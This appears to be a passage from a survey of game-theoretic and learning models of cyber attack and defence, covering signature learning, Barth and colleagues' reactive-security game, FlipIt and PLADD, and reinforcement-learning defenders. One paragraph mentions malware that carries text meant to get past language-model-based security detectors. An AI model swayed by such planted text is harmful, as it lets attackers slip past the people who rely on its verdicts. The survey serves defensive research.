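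The lower bound weakens if the tokens of the correct signature rarely occur together in normal traffic. Venkataraman and colleagues measure this with an overlap ratio, d. If the signature has ten tokens and normal traffic never contains more than five of them together, d is 0.5. For learners that add up weighted tokens, the bound is then the logarithm of r to the base 1/d. With r = 81 and d = 0.5, the attacker can be sure of forcing only about six mistakes. A real program may make more mistakes than that, but the weaker bound suggests which exploits signature generators can handle.

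A cap on mistakes can also guarantee a limit on the attacker's expected total, which a learning curve cannot do. Suppose a learner makes at most M mistakes, whatever the attacker sends. Every captured packet that got past the filter counts as a mistake, so the sum of misses cannot exceed M, and the attacker's expected total cannot exceed M × p/σ. The attacker can make f(l) rise and fall by choosing when the misses happen, but cannot push their sum above M. For Code Red with σ = 0.001, the defender would lose three or four machines to Winnow's 43 or so mistakes in the example. This argument combines the two models and is not a published result.

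The guarantee depends on correct labels, instant updates and a correct signature that stays the same. Careful monitoring of the attacked machines can supply the labels. Updates are not instant when signatures take time to distribute, and the attacker can then use each mistake on many machines at once. The correct signature changes when the attacker changes exploits, and Venkataraman and colleagues acknowledge that the learner may never converge if this can happen.

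### Whether mass malware adapts

Valizadeh and van Dijk kept the attack fixed because, in their view, mass malware rarely changes after release. They left out misleading samples because in 2019 nobody had seen such an attack outside research.

That absence is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2006, Newsome and colleagues pointed out that no automatic signature generator was yet in wide use, so worm authors had no reason to mislead one. Spammers, who sent mail to millions of people, were already losing money to widely used filters that learned, and had adapted by padding their messages with unrelated words to make them look legitimate.

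Later cases also contradict the claim that malware stays the same after release. The npm worm Shai-Hulud, which was mass malware, returned in modified form after about two months. Google Threat Intelligence Group also found newer samples of PROMPTSTEAL, an espionage tool rather than mass malware, with added disguises and a different way of contacting their controllers.

There is much less evidence of attackers trying to corrupt the learning. FRUITSHELL, a program attackers use to control computers remotely, contains text meant to get past security systems based on language models. That text targets a detector that has already been trained, and it would affect training only if the defender learned from the detector's wrong verdicts. LONGSTREAM more closely resembles an attempt to corrupt the learning. Its code checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, apparently to look like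 a routine administrative program. A poorly designed signature generator might treat those checks as essential and miss the next version without them, although Google Threat Intelligence Group describes them only as camouflage. The assumption that attacks stay fixed is therefore out of date for some malware that spreads widely, but in the cases described here, deliberate poisoning of a signature generator has been shown only in the laboratory.

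## Moving defences to where the last attacks came

A defender who can't recognise the next exploit may still be able to predict where it will arrive. In 2009, Barth and colleagues modelled a defender who learns this way, dividing a fixed budget among the ways into a system and shifting it as attacks come in. The attacker always collects the reward, and the defender can only increase the cost of attacking. The game does not include signatures or a probability of detection.

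### The reactive-security game

The game takes place on an attack graph, a map of the footholds in a system and the steps, or edges, between them. Each foothold has a reward, which is its value to the attacker. Each edge has an attack surface, w, which measures how hard the step is to defend. Spending d on defending an edge adds d/w to the attacker's cost of using it. Barth and colleagues compare this to blocking a hallway with bricks, where a wider hallway needs more bricks for a wall of the same height.

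In each round the attacker sees how the defender has divided the budget B, then chooses a path from the start. The attacker doesn't have to be rational. After the attack, the defender learns the path and the attack surface of each edge on it, for instance from intrusion logs. The defender never learns the rewards, and doesn't know that an edge exists until the attacker uses it.

The attacker's cost rises in proportion to the defender's spending, so no edge ever closes completely. A single patch, by contrast, does nothing until someone installs it and then stops an exploit outright. Barth and colleagues take the view of a chief security officer, for whom the combined effect of hundreds of such steps looks gradual.

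### Three rounds on two edges

The defender keeps a weight for each edge and divides the budget among the edges in proportion to their weights. Whenever an attack uses an edge, the defender multiplies that edge's weight by (1/β)^(1/w), where β is between 0 and 1. A smaller β makes the defender react more strongly.

Suppose attackers can reach a customer database through the company's website or its remote-access gateway. Both edges have a surface of 1, the budget is 100, and β is 2/3, so each attack multiplies the attacked edge's weight by 1.5.

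| Round | Spent on website | Spent on gateway | Attack comes through | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | Website | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | Website | 60 |
| 3 | 69 | 31 | Gateway | 31 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | | |

After three attacks the weights are 2.25 and 1.5, which gives the same 60–40 split as after the first. If the gateway had a surface of 4, the third attack would have multiplied its weight by only 1.11, because money spent there achieves less.

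Unlike in this example, the defender in the full algorithm starts with no known edges, so the first attack through any edge meets no defence there. The defender also reacts less strongly to each new attack over time. After s attacks on E known edges, the factor for a surface of 1 is 1 + √(2 ln E/(s + 1)), and the defender recalculates all the weights with this factor. For two known edges, the factor is 1.59 after three attacks, 1.12 after 99 and 1.012 after 9,999.

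The method comes from machine learning. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, introduce it with the example of a gambler who lets several friends bet for him. He divides each race's stake among them by how well they have done so far, and hopes to do nearly as well as if he had given everything to the luckiest friend. In the security game, the edges replace the friends and the cost to the attacker replaces the winnings.

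### Regret

The three attacks in the table cost the attacker 141 in total. If the defender had kept the whole budget on the website, the same three attacks would have cost 200. The difference of 59, or about 20 a round, is the defender's regret. Regret is how much better the best fixed choice, picked in hindsight, would have done than the learner did against the same moves.

The attacker's profit is the reward minus the cost. Both sides of the comparison use the same attacks, so the rewards cancel out and the defender's regret equals the attacker's extra profit. The defender can therefore do well without knowing the attacker's rewards.

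Barth and colleagues prove that after T rounds the attacker's extra average profit is at most

B√(ln E/(2T)) + B(ln E + v)/T,

where E is the number of edges in the graph and v is the average of 1/w over them. The v term pays for the free first attack on each edge. With ten edges and surfaces of 1, the bound is 0.14B after 100 rounds and 0.011B after 10,000.

Those figures may be too low. The proof takes its main term from Freund and Schapire's work on the same method, but for the same β their term is √(2 ln E/T), twice as large as the one in the proof. With their term, the bounds become about 0.25B and 0.022B, though they shrink at the same rate.

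One weakness of regret as a measure of security is that it holds the attacks fixed. An attacker who saw the whole budget spent on the website would have used the gateway every time, at no cost. The best plan in hindsight would therefore have failed against this attacker.

Freund and Schapire (1996) address that problem in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, where the opponent moves after seeing the learner's allocation, as the attacker does here. They show that the learner's average result falls short of the value of the game by no more than the regret bound. The value is the best result a player can secure against an opponent who always finds the weak spot.

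If all ten edges lead directly from the start, the value is B/10, which the defender secures by spending equally on each. After 100 rounds the regret bound still exceeds B/10, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. The guarantee becomes positive after about 175 rounds with the smaller constant and 525 with the larger one. After 10,000 rounds, the attacker must have paid at least about 0.08B per round on average.

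How long this takes depends on what counts as a round. A company with one serious intrusion a week would need 192 years for 10,000 rounds, while a bank that treats each attempted card fraud as a round might need only days.

### Return on attack and the coin-flipping attacker

To calculate a profit, the defender has to measure costs and rewards in the same units. Barth and colleagues therefore also use return on attack, the attacker's total reward divided by the total cost. They prove that this return eventually comes within any chosen percentage of what it would have been against the best fixed allocation, because two large totals with a small difference between them have a ratio close to 1.

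The theorem guarantees a return within 10 per cent of the benchmark only after about 28,000 rounds on the two-edge graph, and only after 2.4 million with ten edges from the start.

No other learning rule can shrink the gap faster. Suppose the attacker tosses a coin to choose between the two edges. Whatever the defender has learned, each attack costs the attacker half the budget on average. But by luck, one edge will have had more attacks than the other. After 100 tosses the busier edge has had about 54 on average, so putting the whole budget there from the start would have made the attacks cost 8 per cent more in total. After 10,000 tosses the gap is 0.8 per cent. It shrinks like 1/√T, the same rate as in the upper bound.

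The lower bound confirms the theorem's rate, but not how many rounds are needed. Against the coin-flipping attacker, the 10 per cent target takes only about 64 rounds. Harder attackers may account for part of the gap between this and the theorem's figure, but the constants in the proof are also looser than necessary.

Learning can also do better than planning when the planner has guessed wrong about what the attacker wants. Barth and colleagues give the example of a defender with a budget of 9 to protect a satellite office worth 1 to the attacker and a headquarters worth 10. If attackers want profit, the best plan is to spend all 9 on the headquarters, which leaves them a profit of 1 at either place. If they want the highest return on their costs, this plan fails badly because the satellite office costs nothing to attack. The defender should then spend 0.82 on the office and 8.18 on the headquarters.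 A learning defender uses the same rule in both cases.

### When reacting works

This strategy depends mainly on two conditions. First, no single attack can be catastrophic, because the defender learns about each new edge when an attack uses it. A shop can survive the theft of some credit card numbers and defend that route better next time, but a company cannot adapt after an attack that puts it out of business. Second, the defender must be able to move its budget freely. Staff who manage firewalls can switch to database access controls within days, but money already spent on equipment is hard to move.

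Even then, the defender can react too strongly. If the defender on the two-edge graph always moved the whole budget to the edge that was last attacked, an attacker who saw this could alternate between the edges at no cost after the first round. The algorithm does better because it counts all past attacks, but it still overreacts when β is close to 0. After one attack, it puts nearly the whole budget on that edge, so the attacker can use the other at almost no cost. The counts are then equal, the split returns to 50–50, and the cycle repeats. The alternating attacker's average cost is 25 a round, compared with 50 against an even split. With a factor of 1.5 the average is 45, and with 1.05 it is 49.4.

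Reacting too slowly also does harm that the regret bound does not reflect. Suppose that 100 attacks come through the website and the next 100 through the gateway. The algorithm counts all past attacks equally, so the gateway stays poorly defended until its count approaches the website's. By the published formula, each of the first 75 attacks through the gateway costs the attacker less than a tenth of the budget, B. Over all 200 rounds, however, the average cost per attack is about 0.53B, more than the 0.5B under any fixed allocation. The regret is therefore negative, even though the defender left the gateway almost open for those 75 attacks.

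Barth and colleagues' practical advice is more sensible here than their algorithm. They tell security officers to consider all earlier attacks but discount older ones exponentially, which would move money to the gateway sooner. The algorithm in their theorems doesn't discount older attacks. They say the results extend to a benchmark that changes its allocation a fixed number of times, which would be a fairer test against attackers who switch targets, but they leave out the proof.

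### When moving protection makes things worse

Waniek, Michalak and Alshamsi (2019), in *Strategic Attack & Defense in Security Diffusion Games*, tested a similar idea in simulation and got a less encouraging result. Their attacker captures a network one node at a time. The nodes may be people an extremist group wants to recruit or customers a rival company wants to poach. The defender first distributes a fixed amount of protection across the nodes. The attacker sees this distribution and chooses the order in which to capture nodes within a time limit. The time needed to capture the first node equals its number of neighbours plus its protection. For every later node, that sum is divided by the number of its neighbours already captured, so a node surrounded by captured ones takes little time to capture.

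In the repeated version, the attacker finds the best possible order in every round, and the network starts each round uncaptured. The defender multiplies the protection of each node captured in the previous round by a random factor between 1 and 2, then scales the protection of all nodes back to the original total. Waniek and colleagues averaged the results of 100 simulations for each of many starting allocations.

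Allocations that did poorly at first improved, while the best ones got worse, with the attacker capturing more nodes in later rounds than in the first. Most allocations ended up performing at a similar level. Waniek and colleagues attribute the losses to the fixed total amount of protection. Adding protection to the nodes just attacked means taking it from other nodes, which the attacker targets next.

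For example, suppose a network has ten nodes, all connected to one another, with ten units of protection each. Waniek and colleagues prove that an even distribution is the best defence of such a network. An attacker needs 53.8 units of time to capture four nodes. If the attacker captures three and the defender multiplies the protection of those three by 1.5, rescaling to keep the total at 100 leaves the other seven with 8.7 units each. The attacker can then capture four of those seven in 50.1 units of time.

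This doesn't contradict Barth and colleagues' theorems, because the two studies use different benchmarks. The theorems compare the learning defender's average result over many rounds with that of the best fixed allocation for the attacks that occurred. They don't guarantee that a defender who starts with an excellent allocation will improve on it. Waniek and colleagues compare each round with the defender's starting point, and if that was already close to the best, any change is likely to weaken the defence.

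The rule for moving protection also differs. Its factor averages 1.5 in every round instead of shrinking, so the defender's response to the latest attack doesn't weaken over time. It also treats all captured nodes alike. For a given order of attack, one extra unit of protection delays the attacker by a full unit of time at the first node but by only a fifth of a unit at a node with five captured neighbours. The number of captured neighbours therefore corresponds to the attack surface, and a rule like Barth and colleagues' would add less protection to the nodes that fell last. Whether that would have preserved the good allocations is unknown, since neither paper tested it. The defender in the simulations also cares about how many nodes fall before a deadline, and a longer delay doesn't always save a node.

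### Defenders who are people

The people who allocate defence budgets may learn more slowly than an algorithm. In *MORSHED*, Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues (2020) had 145 students each divide 24 units of defence among the edges of two small attack graphs, for ten rounds on each. After every round the students learned only whether the attack had succeeded. They received $5 for taking part, plus $7.50 for each graph they had defended successfully in a randomly chosen round.

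In one graph every path to the target went through the same edge, so the best choice was to put all 24 units there. Only 27 per cent of the students did so, while the others put some of their units on edges where they achieved less. From the fifth round on, the average amount on the critical edge was higher than in the first round, but the total increase over the ten rounds was just one unit. In the other graph, 29 per cent put no units on a useless edge, and the average amount put there fell slightly.

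The students had much less information than Barth and colleagues' defender, who sees the path of every attack. They were also not security professionals, though Abdallah and colleagues cite research in which professionals misjudged probabilities in similar ways. In ten rounds of success or failure, these students learned very little about where to defend.

Abdallah and colleagues then simulated a defender who does see the paths. This defender counts how often each path appeared in the most recent attacks and chooses the allocation that would minimise the expected loss if those frequencies continued. The attacker's chance of getting through an edge falls exponentially with the money spent on defending it. The table compares this defender with a fixed defence that concentrates on the smallest set of edges separating the attacker from the target. Each entry gives the chance of a successful attack,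 first with the fixed defence and then with learning.

| System | Attacker repeats one path | Attacker picks paths at random | Attacker picks the path used least recently often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 12.4% → 0.7% | 13.9% → 9.7% | 13.9% → 9.7% |
| Industrial control system | 3.3% → 1.0% | 3.4% → 2.9% | 3.5% → 3.5% |
| Internet telephony | 33.7% → 8.4% | 34.8% → 31.3% | 35.4% → 31.3% |
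| Power grid | 43.1% → 8.6% | 43.9% → 16.8% | 44.8% → 18.6% |

Learning helps the defender greatly against an attacker with fixed habits, but much less against one who avoids such habits. In the industrial control system, it didn't help against the attacker who switched to neglected paths. That attacker is still weaker than the one in Barth and colleagues' game, who sees the current allocation and can choose the cheapest path directly. Abdallah and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to correct the defender's biases, and combining the two methods gave the largest average gain.

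### Low regret and containment

Low regret and worm containment can both be called learning, but containment is the stricter standard. Low regret requires only that the average regret per round go to zero, so the total can keep growing. With ten edges, Barth and colleagues' bound on total regret is 14B after 100 rounds and 111B after 10,000, growing roughly like √T. Containment requires the sum of misses to stop growing. A miss probability that falls like 1/√l goes to zero too slowly to meet that condition.

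Regret does not show that Barth and colleagues' defender has a learning exponent of 0.5, because regret is measured against a benchmark that may itself be poor. If every possible allocation lets the attacker reach the database, a defender with no regret still loses the database every round. The miss probability is not measured against a benchmark. It also describes how well the defender recognises an attack, while the allocation describes only where the defender expects one.

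The two can meet when one of the learner's options never fails. In Freund and Schapire's general bound, the term that grows like √T depends on the losses of the best option. If that option has no losses, the term disappears and the learner's expected total loss is at most ln N for N options, however long the game lasts. For example, a defender might choose among ten candidate signatures, one of which catches every attack packet, and learn after each packet which candidates would have missed it. That defender could expect at most 2.3 misses in total. Barth and colleagues' game has no such option, because money spent on an edge makes an attack more expensive but never stops it.

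## Games in which both sides learn

In the 2019 models, only the defender improves during an attack. The attacker could also improve by switching to a fresh exploit or disguise whenever the defender has collected L samples of the current one. If the miss probability is (A/(A + l))^2, as in the propagation paper's main example, its average between switches is A/(A + L). With A = 1,000, an attacker who switches every 1,000 samples gets half the moves past the filter, however long the attack lasts, and one who switches every 19,000 samples gets 5 per cent past it. Against such an attacker, a defender who would contain an unchanging worm at about 80 machines does no better than one whose learning has stagnated. This follows from the model and is not a published result.

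A larger botnet leaks samples faster, so the attacker needs new exploits more often. With σ = 0.001 and Code Red's scan rate, 100 infected machines give the defender about 1,000 samples an hour, and the attacker needs a new exploit every hour. With 10,000 machines it needs 100 an hour. No stock of exploits would last long at that rate, but a program that kept disguising one exploit in new ways might keep up if each new disguise made the old samples useless to the defender.

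### Erasing what the attacker knows

A defender can also make the attacker's knowledge out of date. In FlipIt, a game that van Dijk and three colleagues published in 2013, an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a server. Either can seize it at any time and then holds it until the other moves. Neither sees the other's moves, so a player is sure of holding the server only at the moment of seizing it. A player's payoff is the time spent in control minus a fixed amount of time for each move. In the basic game, seizing the server does not get easier for the attacker with repetition.

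*Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (Jones, Outkin and colleagues, 2015) added an attacker who learns. In PLADD (Probabilistic Learning Attacker, Dynamic Defender), an attack now takes a random length of time, usually long at first. After the attacker's first success, later attack times come from a second distribution, in which short times are more likely.

The defender has two moves, and both work immediately. A "take" recovers the server but leaves the attacker's knowledge intact and doesn't interrupt an attack already under way. A "morph" recovers the server, cancels any attack under way and sends the attacker back to the slow distribution. Restoring a server from a clean copy is roughly a take, because the vulnerability the attacker used is still there. Rearranging the server's memory or changing its address is closer to a morph.

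The game deducts a fixed amount from the attacker's payoff for starting each attack and a further amount for as long as the attack lasts. The attacker notices when it loses the server or when the defender morphs, while the defender sees as little as it does in FlipIt.

Suppose a new attacker needs ten days on average to break in, an experienced one needs two, and each attacker's chance of success is the same in every hour of an attack. If the defender only takes the server back every week, the attacker controls it 72 per cent of the time in the long run. Morphing every week cuts this to 28 per cent, because it also erases the attacker's experience.

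Suppose each attack costs as much as a day's control is worth, however long the attack lasts. A rational attacker then gives up if the defender morphs at least once every 4.8 days or takes at least once every 1.75 days. If the defender uses only one kind of move, morphing is the cheaper deterrent as long as a morph costs less than about 2.8 times as much as a take.

Jones and colleagues proved in general that the defender has a strategy that drives a rational attacker out of the game. They also found that moving target defence is not always worth its cost as a deterrent, and that the best policy can jump from not using it to using it as aggressively as possible. A defender who misjudges the costs near that jump could choose the wrong extreme.

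The attacker in PLADD has little to decide. If an attack is more likely to succeed early than late, the attacker should start a new one as soon as it loses the server. It learns only once, after its first success. The defender learns nothing about the attacker and chooses only when to make the attacker start again. Jones and colleagues concluded that practical advice would need a model calibrated on real data.

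### Moving the targets when the evidence mounts

In the moving-target game from the Markov paper, the attacker has to find k hidden machines before the defender moves them. The defender blocks nothing and moves the machines once it has L* samples. Because each move disrupts legitimate users, Valizadeh and van Dijk make moves depend on this evidence, whereas moves in the 2016 game by Maleki and colleagues depend on chance.

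The attacker needs about k/p moves to finish and the defender about L*/σ, so the game is a race between the two. The probabilities below come from the model's rules, with σ = 0.5, no honeypots and constant p:

| Success probability p | Samples before the machines move, L* | Chance of finding ten machines first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.006% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.9% |

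In the first row, the attacker wins about one round in 120, after about 4,800 probes on average. If the defender acts on half as much evidence, the attacker needs about 70 times as many probes. An attacker who gets twice as good at finding machines wins more than a quarter of the rounds, but halving L* cancels nearly all of that gain.

The defender can't lower L* indefinitely, because it would then be moving machines almost constantly. False alarms, which the model leaves out, would also trigger moves. The delayed-learning theorem that Valizadeh and van Dijk apply to this game is too loose to help choose L*, since for the first row its bound on the attacker's chance drops below 1 only when k is at least 26.

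### Populations that switch strategies

PLADD and the moving-target game each have one attacker and one defender. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2025) models large populations of both. Each attacker either attacks or does nothing, and each defender either pays for a defence or goes without. A strategy spreads when it earns more than its population's average, as if members were copying their more successful peers.

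Let w be the value of the defender's assets and v the chance that a defence works. The attacker pays c_a to attack and gains b_a from a successful attack. The defender pays c_d for a defence and gains b_d from one that prevents a breach. Without fines for attackers who get caught, which the full model includes, the payoffs are:

| | Attacker does nothing | Attacker attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Defender: 0; attacker: 0 | Defender: −w; attacker: b_a − c_a |
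| Defence | Defender: b_d − c_d; attacker: 0 | Defender: v·b_d − (1 − v)w − c_d; attacker: (1 − v)b_a − c_a |

If x is the share of attackers who attack and y the share of defenders who defend, then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(1 − v·y)b_a − c_a]

dy/dt = y(1 − y)[b_d − c_d + x(v·w − (1 − v)b_d)]

The first bracket is what an attacker gains on average by attacking instead of doing nothing. The second is what a defender gains by defending. When a bracket is positive, that strategy spreads, slowly at first if almost nobody uses it yet. Four outcomes can be stable, meaning that the populations return to them after a small disturbance:

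| Outcome | Stable if |
|---|---|
| Nobody attacks or defends | c_a > b_a and c_d > b_d |
| All attack, nobody defends | c_a < b_a and c_d > v(b_d + w) |
| All defend, nobody attacks | c_a > (1 − v)b_a and c_d < b_d |
| All attack and all defend | c_a < (1 − v)b_a and c_d < v(b_d + w) |

The 1 + v in the paper's third condition is a sign error, since the stability calculation behind that condition gives 1 − v.

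With w = 1, b_d = 0.6, b_a = 0.8 and costs of 0.3 for both sides, defenders abandon a defence that works less than 19 per cent of the time, and everybody attacks. Between 19 and 62.5 per cent, attack and defence both persist. Above 62.5 per cent, attackers give up, even though the defence may still fail more than a third of the time. A defender who learns could therefore drive out these attackers long before the miss probability approached zero. This is much harder against a worm, because the cost of one more scan is close to zero, so the defence has to work nearly every time before attacking stops being worthwhile.

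When two outcomes are stable, the relative speed at which attackers and defenders switch strategies can determine which one they reach. With w = b_d = 0.7, c_d = 0.5, b_a = 0.5, c_a = 0.4 and v = 0.3, either the defenders drive out the attackers or the attackers make defence not worthwhile. If half of each population is active at the start, attack and defence both spread at first. Attackers begin to quit once 67 per cent of defenders defend, and defenders begin to quit once 71 per cent of attackers attack. If both populations switch at the same speed, defence reaches its 67 per cent threshold first and attacks die out. If attackers switch ten times as fast as defenders, defence dies out instead.

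The populations can also cycle. This happens if defending is worthwhile only when attacks are common, and attacking is worthwhile only when defences are rare. As attacks rise, more defenders defend, which makes attacks fall. Defence then declines until attacks return. In the first example, with v = 0.7, reducing b_d from 0.6 to 0.1 is enough to cause this cycling, which continues indefinitely around a point where 30 per cent of attackers attack and 89 per cent of defenders defend.

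Bashir and colleagues exclude this case by requiring b_d to be greater than c_d, which makes defence worthwhile even if nobody attacks. This requirement is hard to justify, because a company that nobody attacks avoids a breach whether or not it has a defence, but in this model it gets the benefit only if it has one.

Of 100,000 games drawn at random within these limits, only 1.6 per cent had two stable outcomes, and the rest had one. The most common stable outcome, at 39.8 per cent, was for everybody to attack and everybody to defend. When attackers faced an expected fine of 0.1, on a scale where assets are worth at most 1, the most common outcome became defence without attack.

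These percentages describe the ranges from which they drew the numbers, not real networks. They report that defence without attack is stable most often when v is about 0.9, and attribute the decline at higher v to the high cost of a near-perfect defence. That explanation conflicts with the model, because c_d doesn't depend on v and, by the conditions above, raising v can only make that outcome more likely to be stable. The decline must come from how they sampled or counted the games.

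### Players who revise their beliefs

The populations in these equations know the payoffs and never have to work out what the other side is doing. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) models one attacker and one defender who may both be wrong about the game. The test network has 64 servers. At each step, the attacker either attacks or waits, and the defender either waits or recovers all the servers, which interrupts service for customers. The attacker sees everything, including the defender's alerts, while the defender sees only the alerts, some of which ordinary customers set off.

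Each player has a list of conjectures, which are possible descriptions of the game or the opponent, such as how many steps ahead the attacker plans. After each observation, the player updates the probability of every conjecture by Bayes' rule, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and plans a few steps ahead as if it were true.

The true description may not be among the conjectures a player considers. Hammar and colleagues proved that, once the game stops changing, each player's beliefs settle on the conjectures that best fit the observations, but they did not prove that the strategies also settle. If the strategies do settle, the result is an equilibrium in which each player does as well as possible given its beliefs, even if those beliefs are false.

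In simulations, the defender needed five steps to find out which of two planning horizons the attacker was using, and 18 steps to decide between two possible numbers of customers. Convergence slowed as the number of possibilities grew, from 6.7 minutes of computing with two possible horizons to 137 minutes with eight. The defender's costs rose with the error in its beliefs. When the number of customers changed at every step, the defender's beliefs never converged.

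Hammar and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which each player repeatedly learned the best reply to the other's latest strategy. The defender's cost then went up and down without settling, whereas with conjectures it was much steadier. These swings can arise in a game with one server because the defender does best to recover the server when its suspicion passes a threshold, and the attacker does best to attack only while that suspicion is low. When one player moves its threshold, the other has a reason to move its own.

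Fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's average behaviour so far, nearly converged, but only after about 4,800 minutes. Hammar and colleagues caution that the times are not directly comparable, because fictitious play assumes correct models and unlimited computing power.

They also compared their defender with Snort, a widely used intrusion detection program, on a working copy of the network. The defender adjusted when the mix of alerts changed, and did well both at blocking attack traffic and at avoiding disruption to customers. But the attacker followed a fixed rule and attacked at every step, so the test doesn't show how the defender would perform against an attacker that learns.

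### Attackers and defenders trained by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) used this method to train an attacker and a defender against each other, each with its own copy of the learning algorithm. The attacker spreads ransomware, which locks a victim's files until somebody pays, through a simulated network of 50 machines. The attacker wins if it controls more than 80 per cent of them. The defender can scan the machines, make them harder to attack, or restore them to a clean state, which carries the largest penalty.

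Two attacker-defender pairs were trained. In the first, the attacker sees only the machines it controls and their neighbours. In the second, the attacker is pessimistically assumed to see everything the defender sees. Both attackers learned to beat their opponents within about 500 games. The first defender took until about game 3,000 to recover. The second never recovered and only learned to lose by less. Training it for up to 10,000 games made it perform worse.

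Galinkin and colleagues then stopped training and ran 500 test games for each pairing. Both defenders did well against a scripted attacker that neither had met in training. The first defender did better on average across all tests. The pessimistic defender did badly against the learned attacker with less information, even though it had trained against a better-informed one. It used 42 per cent of its actions to restore machines, compared with 33 per cent for the first defender, and put less effort into making them harder to attack.

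Galinkin and colleagues infer that training against a learning attacker prepares a defender better than training against a scripted one. Their experiment can't establish that, because they trained no defender against a scripted attacker for comparison. The experiment does show that training against a stronger opponent can leave a defender worse prepared for a weaker one.

The method in *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) starts with a few simple strategies for each side and finds an equilibrium among them. It then uses reinforcement learning to look for a better reply for each player, adds these replies to the list, and repeats the process. If an attacker can find a way around the current defence, the defender has to deal with it in the next round.

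They applied the method to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that has been breaking into American infrastructure since at least mid-2021. The simulated network starts with ten devices, many of them already compromised. The defender earns credit for useful work the devices complete, and loses credit for compromised devices and for its own actions. In one version, the attacker also has a zero-day exploit. Until the attacker first uses it, the defender knows only the range of exploits it might be.

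The table gives average payoffs against the trained attacker. The preset defence scans every seven days and resets everything every 30.

| Defence | Attacker, no zero-day | Defender, no zero-day | Attacker, zero-day | Defender, zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1,328 | −15 | 612 | −32 |
| None | 1,274 | −38 | 954 | −108 |
| Preset | 840 | −442 | 780 | −1,500 |

The trained defence was the best for the defender in both versions, but without a zero-day, the attacker did slightly better against it than against no defence at all. The preset defence reduced the attacker's payoff by more than a third, at a much higher cost to the defender. A defender's reward is therefore a poor measure of how far the attacker gets. (The two versions value work differently, so comparing them doesn't reveal the effect of the zero-day.)

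The trained defence also worked against an attacker who acted at random. In the zero-day version, the defender's payoff was −24, compared with −68 with no defence. The trained attacker was less adaptable. In the version without a zero-day, its payoff against the preset defence was 840, lower than the random attacker's 1,044.

Defenders trained against learning attackers coped well with unfamiliar attackers that were scripted or random, but these are fairly easy tests. In Galinkin and colleagues' experiment, the pessimistic defender failed the harder test, against a less-informed learned attacker. No attacker in that experiment could practise against the finished defender after training ended, as a patient criminal might.

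### People against adaptive attackers

In *Security under Uncertainty* (2017), Frédéric Moisan and Cleotilde Gonzalez tested human defenders and report that they had more difficulty against adaptive attackers than against attackers who chose at random.

One possible explanation is that people learn too slowly to keep up with an adaptive attacker. Another is that they fall into habits the attacker can exploit no matter how fast they learn.

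In a 2013 paper, Varun Dutt, Young-Suk Ahn and Gonzalez simulated a security analyst who judges each event by its similarity to remembered ones. An attacker who kept changing methods would make those memories less useful.

### Learning speed and final strategies

To find out how much a defender's learning speed matters against an attacker who also learns, researchers would have to vary that speed and count the attacker's successes. The models and experiments on learning opponents mostly vary something else:

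| Study | What varies | What the authors report |
|---|---|---|
| PLADD | Timing and cost of the defender's moves | Time in control, minus costs |
| Moving-target game | Samples needed before the machines move | Bound on the number of machines found |
| Bashir and colleagues | Costs, benefits and the chance that a defence works | Which outcomes are stable |
| Hammar and colleagues | Number of conjectures | Time to converge; defender's cost for a given error |
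| Galinkin and colleagues | What the attacker knows during training | Rewards of the finished strategies |
| Lanier and Vorobeychik | Costs, network size and range of possible zero-days | Payoffs and compromised devices under the final strategies |
| Moisan and Gonzalez | Attacker's strategy | Defender's performance |

Hammar and colleagues come closest to measuring how the defender's learning speed affects its losses. They show that a longer list of conjectures slows the defender's learning and that larger errors increase its losses, but they measure the two effects separately. They don't report how many more servers a slow learner loses before its beliefs settle. The moving-target game links the attacker's success to how fast the defender reacts. It doesn't cover learning speed, because its defender never gets better at recognising an attack.

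Lanier and Vorobeychik compare final strategies. Galinkin and colleagues do too, but they also include training curves, which show that the attacker learned about six times as fast as the first defender. This learning took thousands of games, each on a fresh network. A company can't lose thousands of networks while its defender learns, so it would have to train the defender in simulation. The learning curve f(l), by contrast, covers a single attack.
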